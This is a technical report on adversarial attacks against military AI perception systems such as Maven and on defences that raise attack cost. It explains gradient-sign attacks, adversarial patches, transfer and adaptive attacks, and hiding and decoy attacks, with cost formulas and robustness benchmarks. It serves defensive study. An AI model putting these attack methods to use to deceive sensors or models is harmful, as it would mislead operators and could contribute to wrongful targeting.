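# Robust models, input preprocessing and data fusion as ways to raise the cost of attacking military AI

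## Military perception systems and how they are attacked

A military perception system is software that finds and identifies objects, such as vehicles, launchers or ships, in data from cameras, radars and radio receivers. Most such systems now rely on machine learning. Engineers train a model, usually a neural network, on many labelled examples, and the model uses the patterns it learned from them to label new data. Someone can cause the model to fail by deliberately altering its input. Here, the attacker is the side that tries to mislead a perception system, and the defender is the side that operates it.

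In December 2022 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published an assessment of attacks on military AI for the US Department of Defense. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) advised the department to develop robust models, preprocessing techniques and proper data fusion to "vastly increase the resource costs to an adversary". A robust model keeps most of its accuracy on altered inputs. Preprocessing changes an input before it reaches the model, and data fusion combines several sensors or models into one estimate. The measure of success is attack cost, which covers everything an attacker spends per successful deception, including intelligence, data, computing, expertise, materials and the risk of exposure. Zhang and colleagues expected a persistent attacker to succeed eventually, and wanted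 to raise the cost of doing so.

### From the sensor to the analyst

The Maven Smart System, an AI targeting platform in use across the US military, is a working example of the whole chain. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could watch it.

For each video frame, the camera turns light from the ground into a grid of numbers, a few for each pixel. Software may crop or rescale the grid before a model processes it. A classifier assigns one label to the whole image, while a detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box. Detectors suit surveillance better because a frame of open country may hold several vehicles or none. Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well they locate and label objects. *Building the Tech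 Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the later steps in Maven, where the software highlights images for intelligence analysts, then carries a request from them to the commanders who choose targets, on to the firing units, and back to analysts who assess the damage.

Camera imagery is one kind of sensor data, or modality. Another is synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from many radar echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite. SAR works at night and through vegetation or snow, and man-made objects tend to show up bright, but people need special training to read the images, which makes the task tempting to automate. A third modality is signals intelligence, the interception of transmissions. A model may, for example, identify the speaker on a radio link or transcribe the speech. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware,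 March 2026) reported that Maven draws on satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and signals intelligence, and that it had more than 20,000 active users. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all of its commands in October 2026, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

How much an attacker gains by misleading a model depends on how analysts use it. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, describes Maven analysts moving from exhaustive scanning to supervision. But she also finds that US intelligence and defence organisations still examine most imagery by hand. A pattern that deceives only the software achieves little when analysts scan everything themselves, but if they look only at what the software has highlighted, they may never see an object it misses.

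Models also err without any attacker. Lawfare reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, so the effect of an attack can only be judged against the ordinary error rate. A single detection can also have grave consequences. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a night in 2019 when Maven flagged a vehicle in Syria that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. A survivor said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

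### Why a small change can flip the output

An image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 numbers, and a model's output depends on all of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this fact to explain why small changes to an image can change the output. The simplest model multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the products and reports "vehicle" if the total is above zero. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. The attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one, so every change reduces the total. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the total falls by ε × m × n. The fall therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

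Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, that n = 10,000 and m = 0.05, and that ε = 0.008, about two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image:

- Clean image: total = 3, so the output is "vehicle".
- Altered image: total = 3 − (0.008 × 0.05 × 10,000) = 3 − 4 = −1, so the output is "no vehicle".

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the total, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If all the weights were equal in size, it would typically shift the total by about 0.04 instead of 4. The attacker therefore needs to know, or guess well, whether increasing each pixel's value raises or lowers the total.

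A neural network has no single weight per pixel, but calculus supplies a local substitute. Engineers train a network by reducing its loss L, a number that is large when the output is wrong. The procedure that computes how the loss depends on the network's parameters can also compute how it depends on each pixel. The resulting list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L. The attacker keeps only the sign of each slope and takes one step that raises the loss:

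x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image and x' is the altered one. For the toy model above, this formula gives exactly the alteration just described. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method. They also used a step about as small as an 8-bit image can record to change the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the single step produces error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent for values of ε from 2 to 32, as *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports. A sixteenfold larger step thus made little difference. A likely reason is that the gradient describes the network only close to the image at which the attacker computed it. The repeated form of the method deals with this by taking many smaller steps of size α and recomputing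 the gradient after each:

x(k+1) = clip[ x(k) + α · sign(∇L at x(k)) ]

The clip operation pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the repeated version to Kurakin and colleagues, who also showed how to steer a model towards a label the attacker chooses. Each step requires another gradient computation, but the attack is usually stronger within the same limit, which makes it a more informative test of a defence.

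Researchers still disagree about why trained networks behave like this. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as the generally accepted one. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) presents it alongside two competing views, an older one that the altered inputs lie in rare pockets that training data almost never cover, and a newer one that models rely on features that predict the label well but are easily disrupted. If these fragile features carry real information, defenders who train a model to ignore them should lose some accuracy on clean data, and separately trained models should end up with the same weak points.

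### What the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows

The calculation so far assumes a digital attack, in which the attacker edits data such as pixels inside the system after the sensor has recorded it. A physical attack alters the scene or the signal before it is recorded. Digital attacks need access to the defender's network, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder with such access could also do more destructive things. Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that, for an attacker who already has access, tampering with the software, data or hardware around the model is often more practical than computing a subtle change to its input.

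An attacker who has not broken into the system has to work through its sensor. Against cameras, the usual tool is the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern designed to cause a vision model to make errors. The attacker computes the pattern using a gradient calculation, confines it to one area and makes it as conspicuous as necessary. It has to survive printing and work at different distances, in different lighting and from a viewing angle that the defender chooses. Against synthetic aperture radar (SAR), the attacker can place reflective objects or transmit false echoes. Against a voice-recognition system, the sender can alter the audio before broadcasting it.

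Attackers also differ in how much they know about the target. An attacker who has the exact model can mount a white-box attack and compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model. Some researchers also use the term when the attacker can submit inputs to the target and observe the outputs, which an enemy's classified system seldom allows. In the common black-box method, the transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, computes the alteration on it, and uses that alteration against the real system. This works because the two models share weak points, and in a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, even the least informed version did serious damage. Real opponents will usually have partial knowledge, such as the model's likely design or a set of images similar to those it was trained on.

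Attackers may also learn about the defence and design an attack to overcome it, which is called an adaptive attack. For example, if the defender rescales every image, a patch computed for one size may stop working, and the adaptive attacker responds by computing a patch that works across the whole range of sizes. Tests that use only older attacks are therefore easy for a defence to pass. Zhang and colleagues left the study of defences against adaptive attacks to future work.

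### Hiding attacks and decoy attacks

A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object (a false negative), while a decoy attack makes it report an object that is not there (a false positive). Decoys are much older than machine learning. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used inflatable tanks to suggest an invasion at the Pas de Calais. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* uses this example to introduce the subject. A decoy can draw fire or attention to the wrong place. Large numbers of decoys can also occupy the analysts who must check each report, until the defender stops trusting the system or switches it off.

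Measures that make it harder to hide objects can make it easier to create decoys, and vice versa. Suppose a defender has three sensors and the attacker can mislead only one. If the system reports an object whenever any sensor detects it, the attacker cannot hide anything but can create a decoy with one false detection. If all three sensors must agree, the decoy fails, but misleading one sensor is enough to hide an object. Requiring two of the three to agree prevents both attacks, unless the attacker can mislead two sensors. Setting the confidence a single model needs to report a detection involves the same trade-off. An experiment that measures only missed objects can therefore make a defence look better than it is.

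A decoy also risks exposing the attack, because it produces a report that someone may check. Once analysts recognise the decoy, the defender has an example to train on. A successful hiding attack produces no report, so the defender may go on missing the object without any sign that something is wrong.

### The RAND assessment and its limits

Zhang and colleagues studied hiding attacks using a hypothetical near-future search for one high-value asset. The defender has far more camera, synthetic aperture radar and signals intelligence data than people can examine, so models process it. At least one of these sources captures the asset. A fusion system weighs the models' detections, and analysts review the positive ones. The attacker wants to keep the asset from being reported and has to do so by physical means.

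Zhang and colleagues concluded that computed hiding attacks pose less risk to the department than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out physically. Patches that worked almost perfectly in digital tests lost their effect on a real vehicle as the camera drone climbed. Simpler methods may also work better with less effort. A speaker-identification model was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings of Mandarin. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent under a computed attack, 56 per cent with added static and 32 per cent with a reduced sampling rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the computed attack, which was designed to corrupt transcription rather than disguise a speaker. Zhang and colleagues also mention FAKEBOB, an attack built for speaker recognition that needs only queries to the model. It succeeded over the air in 70 to 100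 per cent of cases, although laboratory tests of this kind typically take place in a quiet room with the microphone beside the loudspeaker.

The study left out decoys and digital intrusion and covered only a few models. Its signals intelligence work dealt with voices, not radar emissions. Zhang and colleagues did not test a fusion system spanning the three modalities or quantify the attacker's total costs, so "vastly" in the recommendation is a judgement rather than a measurement. Smith and Ingram later repeated the warning that academic attacks may fail in real conditions, but they cite the RAND report in support, so their warning is only partly independent evidence.

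The research is also dated, since it ended in August 2021. At that time, Zhang and colleagues could describe attacks as limited to one kind of sensor, but researchers have since built attacks that deceive two kinds at once.

### Where the three defences act

Preprocessing alters the sensor's data before it reaches the model. Rescaling or smoothing an image, or resampling a recording, can disrupt an alteration that the attacker has tuned to the original input, while leaving the object recognisable. Software can also look for a patch and blank it out at this stage.

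Robust training changes the model itself before deployment. In adversarial training, engineers keep computing new attacks as the model learns and train it on the results. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output.

Data fusion usually combines the models' detections, though some designs merge raw data or intermediate features earlier. It can compare one scene at several image scales, follow an object through successive video frames, or check camera data against radar data. The attacker then needs a deception that works across enough of those inputs at the same place and time. An intruder who can alter the fused result before it reaches the analyst bypasses robust models, input preprocessing and data fusion.

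## What an attack costs and how to measure it

Adversarial training, image rescaling and an added radar all hinder an attacker, but researchers report their effects in different units, such as a drop in accuracy or a number of queries. To compare the defences, an analyst has to convert these results into attack cost. Zhang and colleagues advise the Department of Defense to do this for each system by estimating what an attack would cost the attacker and what a countermeasure would cost the defender.

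### What the attacker pays for

Suppose an attacker wants to hide missile launchers from a camera drone by painting them with a computed pattern. The attacker must first learn something about the defender's sensors and model, collect images, train a substitute model, compute the pattern and test it outdoors. The attacker pays for this work once, however many launchers later carry the pattern, but pays for paint and labour on every launcher.

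| Component | Paid once, to develop the attack | Paid at each use |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Likely design of the model, its training data, its sensors | When and from where a sensor will look |
| Data | Collecting and labelling examples for a substitute model | Usually nothing |
| Computing | Training the substitute, computing the pattern | Little, unless each object needs its own pattern |
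| Expertise | Specialists who design and test the attack | Crews who can apply it correctly |
| Materials | Trial patches, test vehicles, cameras | Paint, panels, reflectors or transmitters |
| Risk of exposure | Leaks, or trials that the defender observes | Discovery of the attack and of the object it was hiding |

Computing is often one of the smaller demands of an attack. When Zhang and colleagues altered speech recordings to deceive a transcription model, each second of audio took about a minute to process. Obtaining data can be a much larger demand. An attacker who has stolen the model can start computing immediately, while one who has only its training data must first train a substitute. An attacker with neither must also find, label and clean new data.

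An attacker has to gather some new intelligence for each attack. For example, a transmitter that adds false echoes to a radar image works only if the attacker can track the radar accurately.

Risk of exposure is the hardest component to estimate. A defender who discovers an attack can easily retrain the model on examples of it, so Zhang and colleagues think a discovered attack works only once. The simplest way to account for this risk is as a limit on how many times the attacker can use the attack.

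### Measures already in use

An early formal measure comes from research on spam filters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined an adversarial cost function a(x), which gives a price to every input x that the attacker might submit. The attacker starts from an ideal input, such as the email that would sell the most, and pays for each departure from it:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − x*ᵢ|

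Here x* is the ideal input, xᵢ is the value of feature i (for instance, whether a certain word appears) and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all the inputs that the filter lets through. For the launcher, it would be the lowest cost of an alteration that makes the detector miss the launcher. A defence that raises this minimum makes every use of the attack more costly.

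The attacker does not know the filter's weights but can send it messages and see which ones it blocks. If the filter is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted features, the attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message. The attacker changes the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the filter accepts it. The last feature changed is therefore one that affects the filter's decision. If features can take any value, the attacker then measures how far each of the others must move to change the decision, which reveals its relative weight. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

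Words are either present or absent, which makes the problem harder. For that case, Lowd and Meek gave a procedure that repeatedly removes a change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the message still gets through. They proved that if all changes count equally, the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

They then tested it on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median attack on the first filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words, changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. On the second, with a list of 1,000 common words, it changed 12 words and took 10,000 queries. More than half of the disguised messages had a cost within 17 per cent of the minimum. These figures exclude the 16 per cent of runs on one filter and 28 per cent on the other in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the filter's decision.

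The number of changed words is a cost each time the attack is used, while the number of queries is part of the cost of developing it. Lowd and Meek counted them separately and assigned no cost to a query, which is reasonable for email because a test message costs almost nothing. Newer methods for image models need far less guesswork. Smith and Ingram mention one, the Hop-Skip-Jump attack, which estimates where the model's output changes and is designed to use few queries. But against a military system, a single query could mean parking a vehicle under a drone and then finding out what the defender's software reported. A military attacker faces two questions that Lowd and Meek left open: what an attacker could learn by observation alone where queries are too expensive, and whether any of it would still be useful after the defender retrained the model.

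Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual for an international standard on the security of computing products, takes a broader approach. An evaluator plays the part of an attacker with a given "attack potential" and tries to break the product. The levels run from Basic through Enhanced-Basic and Moderate to High. At the lowest, the evaluator searches public information for known weaknesses, and at higher levels analyses the product's design in a structured way. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, lists the five factors behind the score:

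- elapsed time
- expertise
- knowledge of the target
- window of opportunity
- equipment

PSA Certified (2022), a scheme for which the chip designer Arm publishes the attack methods, replaces "window of opportunity" with access to the target.

Attack potential includes factors that a query count omits, above all skill and access, but it has drawbacks as a measure of attack cost. It grades how difficult an attack is, whereas an army cares how many vehicles it can hide for the money. It is also generic. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, which adapts the score to one family of secure systems, notes that many other fields of technology have needed their own version. A version for perception models would have to define, for example, how much access an attacker has to a sensor that passes overhead twice a day.

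Most experiments on perception models report only the attack success rate, the share of attempts that cause the intended error. This rate depends heavily on which attempts the experimenter counts. If a detector already misses 20 per cent of all vehicles, a pattern with no effect will appear to hide 20 per cent of them unless the experimenter counts only vehicles that the detector found without the pattern. The rate also depends on how many looks the detector gets. A pattern that hides a vehicle in 90 per cent of independent looks will hide it through ten looks in a row only about 35 per cent of the time. The useful measure is therefore the success rate over the whole period during which the object has to stay hidden.

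### Cost per successful deception

A simple formula combines these quantities. Let D be the cost of developing the attack, N the number of uses before it stops working, d the cost of each use and s the success rate. Over its lifetime the attack costs D + N × d and succeeds N × s times. Dividing the first by the second gives the cost per success:

C = (D/N + d) / s

The following values, in dollars, are illustrative and do not describe any real attack.

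| Case | D | N | d | s | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 200,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.8 | 875 |
| The defence lowers the success rate | 200,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.2 | 3,500 |
| The defender ends the attack sooner | 200,000 | 20 | 500 | 0.8 | 13,125 |
| Both | 200,000 | 20 | 500 | 0.2 | 52,500 |

Lowering the success rate multiplies the cost by 4, and shortening the attack's life multiplies it by 15. Together they multiply it by 60, because the attacker's whole spending per use, including that use's share of development, is divided by the success rate s. Defences that look modest on their own can therefore be expensive for the attacker when combined.

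Secrecy also raises C by a smaller factor when N is large, because the attacker spreads the development cost over more uses. Suppose that the defender protects its model and data so well that development costs ten times as much, or 2 million dollars. If the attack lasts for 1,000 uses, C rises from 875 to 3,125 dollars, a factor of 3.6. If it lasts for only 20, C rises from 13,125 to 125,625 dollars, a factor of 9.6.

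The second row of the table overstates the benefit to the defender if the attacker can adapt. Suppose the attacker learns of the defence, spends another 200,000 dollars on a new pattern and gets the success rate back to 0.8. With N at 1,000, C is then 1,125 instead of 3,500. The defender therefore needs to know how much extra development spending would reverse a fall in s.

The formula treats N and s as separate, but in practice a failed attempt may reveal the attack. If each use carries a 5 per cent chance of a discovery that ends the attack, the attacker gets 20 uses on average, compared with 1,000 if the chance is 0.1 per cent. A defence that makes attacks fail visibly can therefore reduce both N and s. The defender may have to rely on spot checks to find successful hiding attacks.

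Realistic values are hard to find. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving vehicles, a field with much more open research than the military one. They tabulated which sensor each study attacked, how much the attacker knew and where the test took place, but not the expense of the attack. They also found too little real-world testing and a bias towards short evaluations, which cannot show how long an attack keeps working. For now, an analyst can often take s from a published experiment but has to estimate D, N and d.

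### The cheapest alternative sets a ceiling

An attacker who wants to hide a vehicle can also cover it with a tarpaulin or lay smoke. On a radio link, adding noise may be enough. A sensible attacker will switch to one of these methods once it costs less per success than the computed attack. If a tarpaulin hides a launcher for 2,000 dollars per success, again an invented figure, then raising C from 875 to 52,500 dollars raises what the attacker pays only to 2,000. Any money the defender spends on pushing C above 2,000 dollars does not raise this attacker's costs further.

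The comparison must include the failures and side effects of the simple methods. Smoke drifts and reveals activity, and a tarpaulin may hide what a vehicle is but not that something is there. Zhang and colleagues looked at several ways of hiding objects from synthetic aperture radar. Corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a strong echo back to the radar, are cheap and portable, but they show up as bright spots that are easy to find without AI and could prompt the defender to send a camera. Radar-absorbing paint costs too much for most ground vehicles. Parking behind a hill works only from some directions, and the attacker does not choose the direction the radar looks from.

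A transmitter that inserts false echoes is more demanding, but it can deceive human analysts as well as the software. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker with such a transmitter would have no reason to send a pattern that misleads only a model. Their speaker-identification test, in which plain static worked better than the computed attack, is consistent with this conclusion.

Some defences raise the cost of even simple methods, such as hiding a vehicle under a tarpaulin. Training a detector to ignore computed patterns does not, but adding a radar may, since cloth that blocks a camera does not necessarily block radar. Training the detector on pictures of covered vehicles could also help. Defenders therefore need to test each defence against simple methods as well as computed attacks.

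Closing off the simple methods also makes computed attacks relatively more attractive. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security and the accuracy of its models, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route.

### How much secrecy costs the attacker

An obvious way to raise D is to keep the model secret. Zhang and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker who knows less and less can do. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as cars, ships and dogs. The defender's model, a small convolutional network (the standard type for images), labelled 73 per cent of clean images correctly.

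The attacker used the fast gradient sign method to make 10,000 altered images that were new to the defender's model. Every version of the attack except the white-box one was a transfer attack. When the attacker did not know the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers), the experimenters assumed the attacker guessed it wrong.

| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy (points) | Accuracy left (%) |
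|---|---|---|
| The exact model (white-box) | 65 | 8 |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10 |
| Training data only | 57 | 16 |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15 |
| Neither (black-box) | 55 | 18 |

An attacker with no inside knowledge thus did about 85 per cent as much damage as a perfectly informed one. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would be right 10 per cent of the time, so even the black-box attack left the model close to useless. If success is roughly proportional to the fall in accuracy, complete secrecy raises C by only about 18 per cent by lowering the success rate. The rest of its value comes from the extra work of gathering data and training a substitute, which the experiment did not measure.

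Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend protecting the model's parameters and training data first. The falls in accuracy give little support for that order: the attacker lost 6 points without the architecture and 5 without the data, a difference too small to rank them on one small test. The stronger reason to protect the data is the work an attacker would need to do to replace them. An architecture is also easier to guess because, as Raff and colleagues point out, many vision systems start from the same publicly available networks.

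Zhang and colleagues also tried limiting what a thief gains by stealing a model. The defender divides its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, deploys one and keeps the others in reserve. If someone steals the deployed model, the defender replaces it, and the thief is again limited to a black-box attack. But each model learns from less data. With three models, accuracy under the black-box attack was 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. They therefore suggest the method only where theft is likely.

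There are several reasons not to apply these numbers to a military system:

- The images measure 32 by 32 pixels and contain one object each, so the task is much simpler than finding a vehicle in a landscape.
- The defender's network was small and less accurate than publicly available models for the same images. The report describes it as having three layers in one place and 64 hidden layers in another, which leaves it unclear how wrong the attacker's guess of 32 was.
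- The attack was digital and could change every pixel, which paint on a vehicle cannot do.
- The "independent" data of the black-box attacker were probably very similar to the defender's, because CIFAR-10 is so uniform. Zhang and colleagues raise this themselves. When they blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, the defender's accuracy rose from 18 to 20 per cent.

Blurring is a mild change compared with the difference between two countries' satellite archives, and other tests suggest that secrecy can give more protection. Raff and colleagues cite work by Richards and colleagues (2021) in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for those with full knowledge. That fall in the success rate would by itself triple C. FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition, succeeded in 34 to 68 per cent of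 cases when its developers computed it on one model and used it on another. The CIFAR-10 result suggests only that secrecy may fail to protect a model when the attacker can obtain similar data. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the department repeat the experiment on the models it uses.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Several researchers doubt that attackers outside a laboratory go to this much effort. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2018 and, according to Zhang and colleagues, judged many of the assumed attackers unrealistic or contrived. Smith and Ingram cite "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, for the view that practical attacks on AI may not involve computing gradients at all. Zhang and colleagues failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the examples in those papers were cherry-picked.

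Raff and colleagues make the case most fully. They argue that someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. Malware writers can get past virus scanners with ready-made tools that scramble a file's contents. A printed pattern on a hat may defeat face recognition, but anyone watching can also see that the wearer has something to hide.

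Raff and colleagues reviewed eight incidents and demonstrations that others had presented as practical or real-world attacks. In the costliest, criminals stole $77 million through a Chinese government tax system, using stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past its face recognition. The case closest to the transfer attacks in the CIFAR-10 experiment involved the email security company Proofpoint. The attackers built a copy of its spam filter from data the product left in emails, then used the copy to find messages that would get through. But the attackers were third parties who reported the weakness, and Raff and colleagues note that other parts of the company's filtering still worked.

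They also offer a rule for when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Assume that every attack deceives the ordinary model, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors are equally serious. The ordinary model then errs at a rate of 1 − A + pA, and the robust one at 1 − A + z, so the robust model is better only if z is less than pA. Few robust models meet this standard when the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs. The robust model would have to be more than 94.05 per cent accurate, before counting the cost of training it.

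The result assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If an error caused by an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the same calculation shows that the robust model could be 8.7 points less accurate, so 86.3 per cent accuracy would be enough. The factor may well be higher than ten for a system that searches for missile launchers.

Raff and colleagues make an exception for governments, whose opponents include states with the resources to try many kinds of attack at once. In their case studies, robust models helped most where data had already been stolen or where attackers had the product and could inspect it. Both can happen in war, since intelligence services steal data and a drone that comes down in enemy territory may have its model on board.

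The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence about states than about criminals. Fraud victims have a loss to explain, but a military whose model misses a launcher has nothing to investigate, and neither side would have much reason to publish the incident.

However, a large budget alone gives a state no reason to choose a computed attack over cheaper tarpaulins if the two work equally well. The state would have a reason if simple methods interfered with the task, as when a vehicle has to keep driving and firing while it stays hidden. It would also have a reason if it could spread the development cost over a whole fleet, but it could easily lose that advantage, because the defender is more likely to notice a pattern that appears on a thousand vehicles.

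## Training models to withstand attack

Ordinary training fits a model only to clean images, so it leaves weak points that an attacker can find by computing gradients. Engineers use adversarial training to remove some of them and so lower s, the share of the attacker's attempts that succeed.

### The attack inside the training loop

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) gives the standard statement of the goal, which goes back to Madry and colleagues in 2017:

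min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The model f has parameters θ and receives an image x, whose correct label is y. The attacker adds an alteration δ, chosen from a set Δ of permitted alterations. The inner "max" picks the alteration that gives the highest loss L for that image, and E averages this worst-case loss over the training images. The outer "min" then picks the parameters that make the average as small as possible.

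In most research Δ contains every alteration that moves no pixel by more than ε. Engineers cannot find the exact maximum for a large network, so they approximate it with the repeated gradient attack. For each batch of training images, they do the following:

1. Add a small random alteration to every image.
2. Run the attack for K steps of size α, keeping every pixel within ε of its original value.
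3. Compute the loss on the attacked images and adjust the model's parameters to lower it.

Training on each batch changes the model slightly, so the engineers have to compute new attacks for the next batch. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten attack steps (K = 10) of size α = 2/255, with a limit of ε = 8/255 on the change to each pixel, on the small CIFAR-10 images. Ten steps of that size could move a pixel by 20/255, so the attack can reach the limit and then change direction.

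How well adversarial training protects a model depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) that early versions used a single gradient step, and the resulting models resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Madry and colleagues therefore trained against the multi-step attack.

A stronger inner attack also takes longer to compute. In each attack step, the computer runs the images forward through the whole network and the gradient back, about as much work as one ordinary update. Training with K attack steps per update therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computing as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues reported that a CIFAR-10 model took 780 minutes to train normally and 5,418 minutes with seven-step adversarial training, or 6.9 times as long, compared with the estimated 8.

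The rule overestimates a little because an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, not for the parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the work in units of one forward pass. An ordinary update takes about 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the gradients. An attack step takes 2, so ten steps take 20. Their method needs one more pass for the clean images and 6 units for the final update, which compares the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. The total is 27 units, or 9 times an ordinary update rather than the 11 the rule gives.

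Shafahi and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation. They process each batch several times in a row, and each time a single backward pass computes both the gradient that improves the model and the gradient that improves the attack. They make proportionally fewer passes through the data, so the total computation hardly changes. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes. The model correctly labelled 86.0 per cent of clean images and 46.8 per cent of images under a 20-step attack. The seven-step version scored 87.3 and 45.8 per cent.

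A defender can also start from a robust model that someone else has trained. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) points out that such models are free to download and that adapting one to a new task takes no more resources than adapting an ordinary model. But an attacker can download the same model and use it as a substitute for the defender's model when computing a transfer attack.

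All of these demands arise during training. Once deployed, an adversarially trained network needs no more computing per image than an ordinary one of the same size, which matters on a drone with limited computing power.

### How much robustness it buys

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It lists each model's clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly) and robust accuracy (the share it still labels correctly under attack). The figures below are from April 2026. For both sets of images, the attack may change each pixel's value by up to 8/255.

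| Images | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Madry and colleagues, published 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best robust model, published 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Best robust model, published 2023 | 75.22 | 42.66 |

AutoAttack changes the label of about 21 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images that the best model labels correctly when clean. It succeeds every time against the ordinary model. If nothing else changed, the fall in s from 1 to 0.21 would multiply the cost per success by 4.7. These figures apply to an attacker who has the exact model, can alter every pixel and stays within the limit of 8/255. An attacker who exceeded that limit would succeed more often.

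Reported robustness scores have often turned out too high. A model called MeanSparse scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would put it first in the RobustBench ranking, but a further attack lowered this to 73.10. Another model fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent. One published defence had zero accuracy under AutoAttack. The low-compute training method of Shafahi and colleagues matched seven-step training in their own tests, but its RobustBench entry scores 41.5 per cent, below the 44.0 of Madry and colleagues. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who introduced the ranking in *RobustBench*, invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks because developers may otherwise fit their defences to the standard test. AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable.

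Robust models usually pay for their resistance with lower clean accuracy. The size of this loss is hard to see in most papers, which seldom report how an ordinary version of the same network performs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, looked up such reference scores for 184 of the 186 robust models then on RobustBench. Compared with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design, the robust models lost on average:

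- 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10
- 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, or 14.0 if only exact matches count
- 8.5 points on ImageNet, where all 30 matches were exact

The ImageNet figures are the most relevant to surveillance because those photographs are larger and more varied. The robust models averaged 73.1 per cent accuracy on clean images and 46.7 per cent under attacks limited to only 4/255. Individual results ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

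These averages allow a more realistic version of the rule that Raff and colleagues gave for when a robust model is worth having. They assumed that it does as well on attacked inputs as on others, which is far from true here. Let p again be the share of inputs that are attacks, z the loss of clean accuracy, R the robust accuracy and w the harm of an error caused by an attack relative to an ordinary error. If every attack deceives the ordinary model, the robust model is better when

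w × p × R > (1 − p) × z

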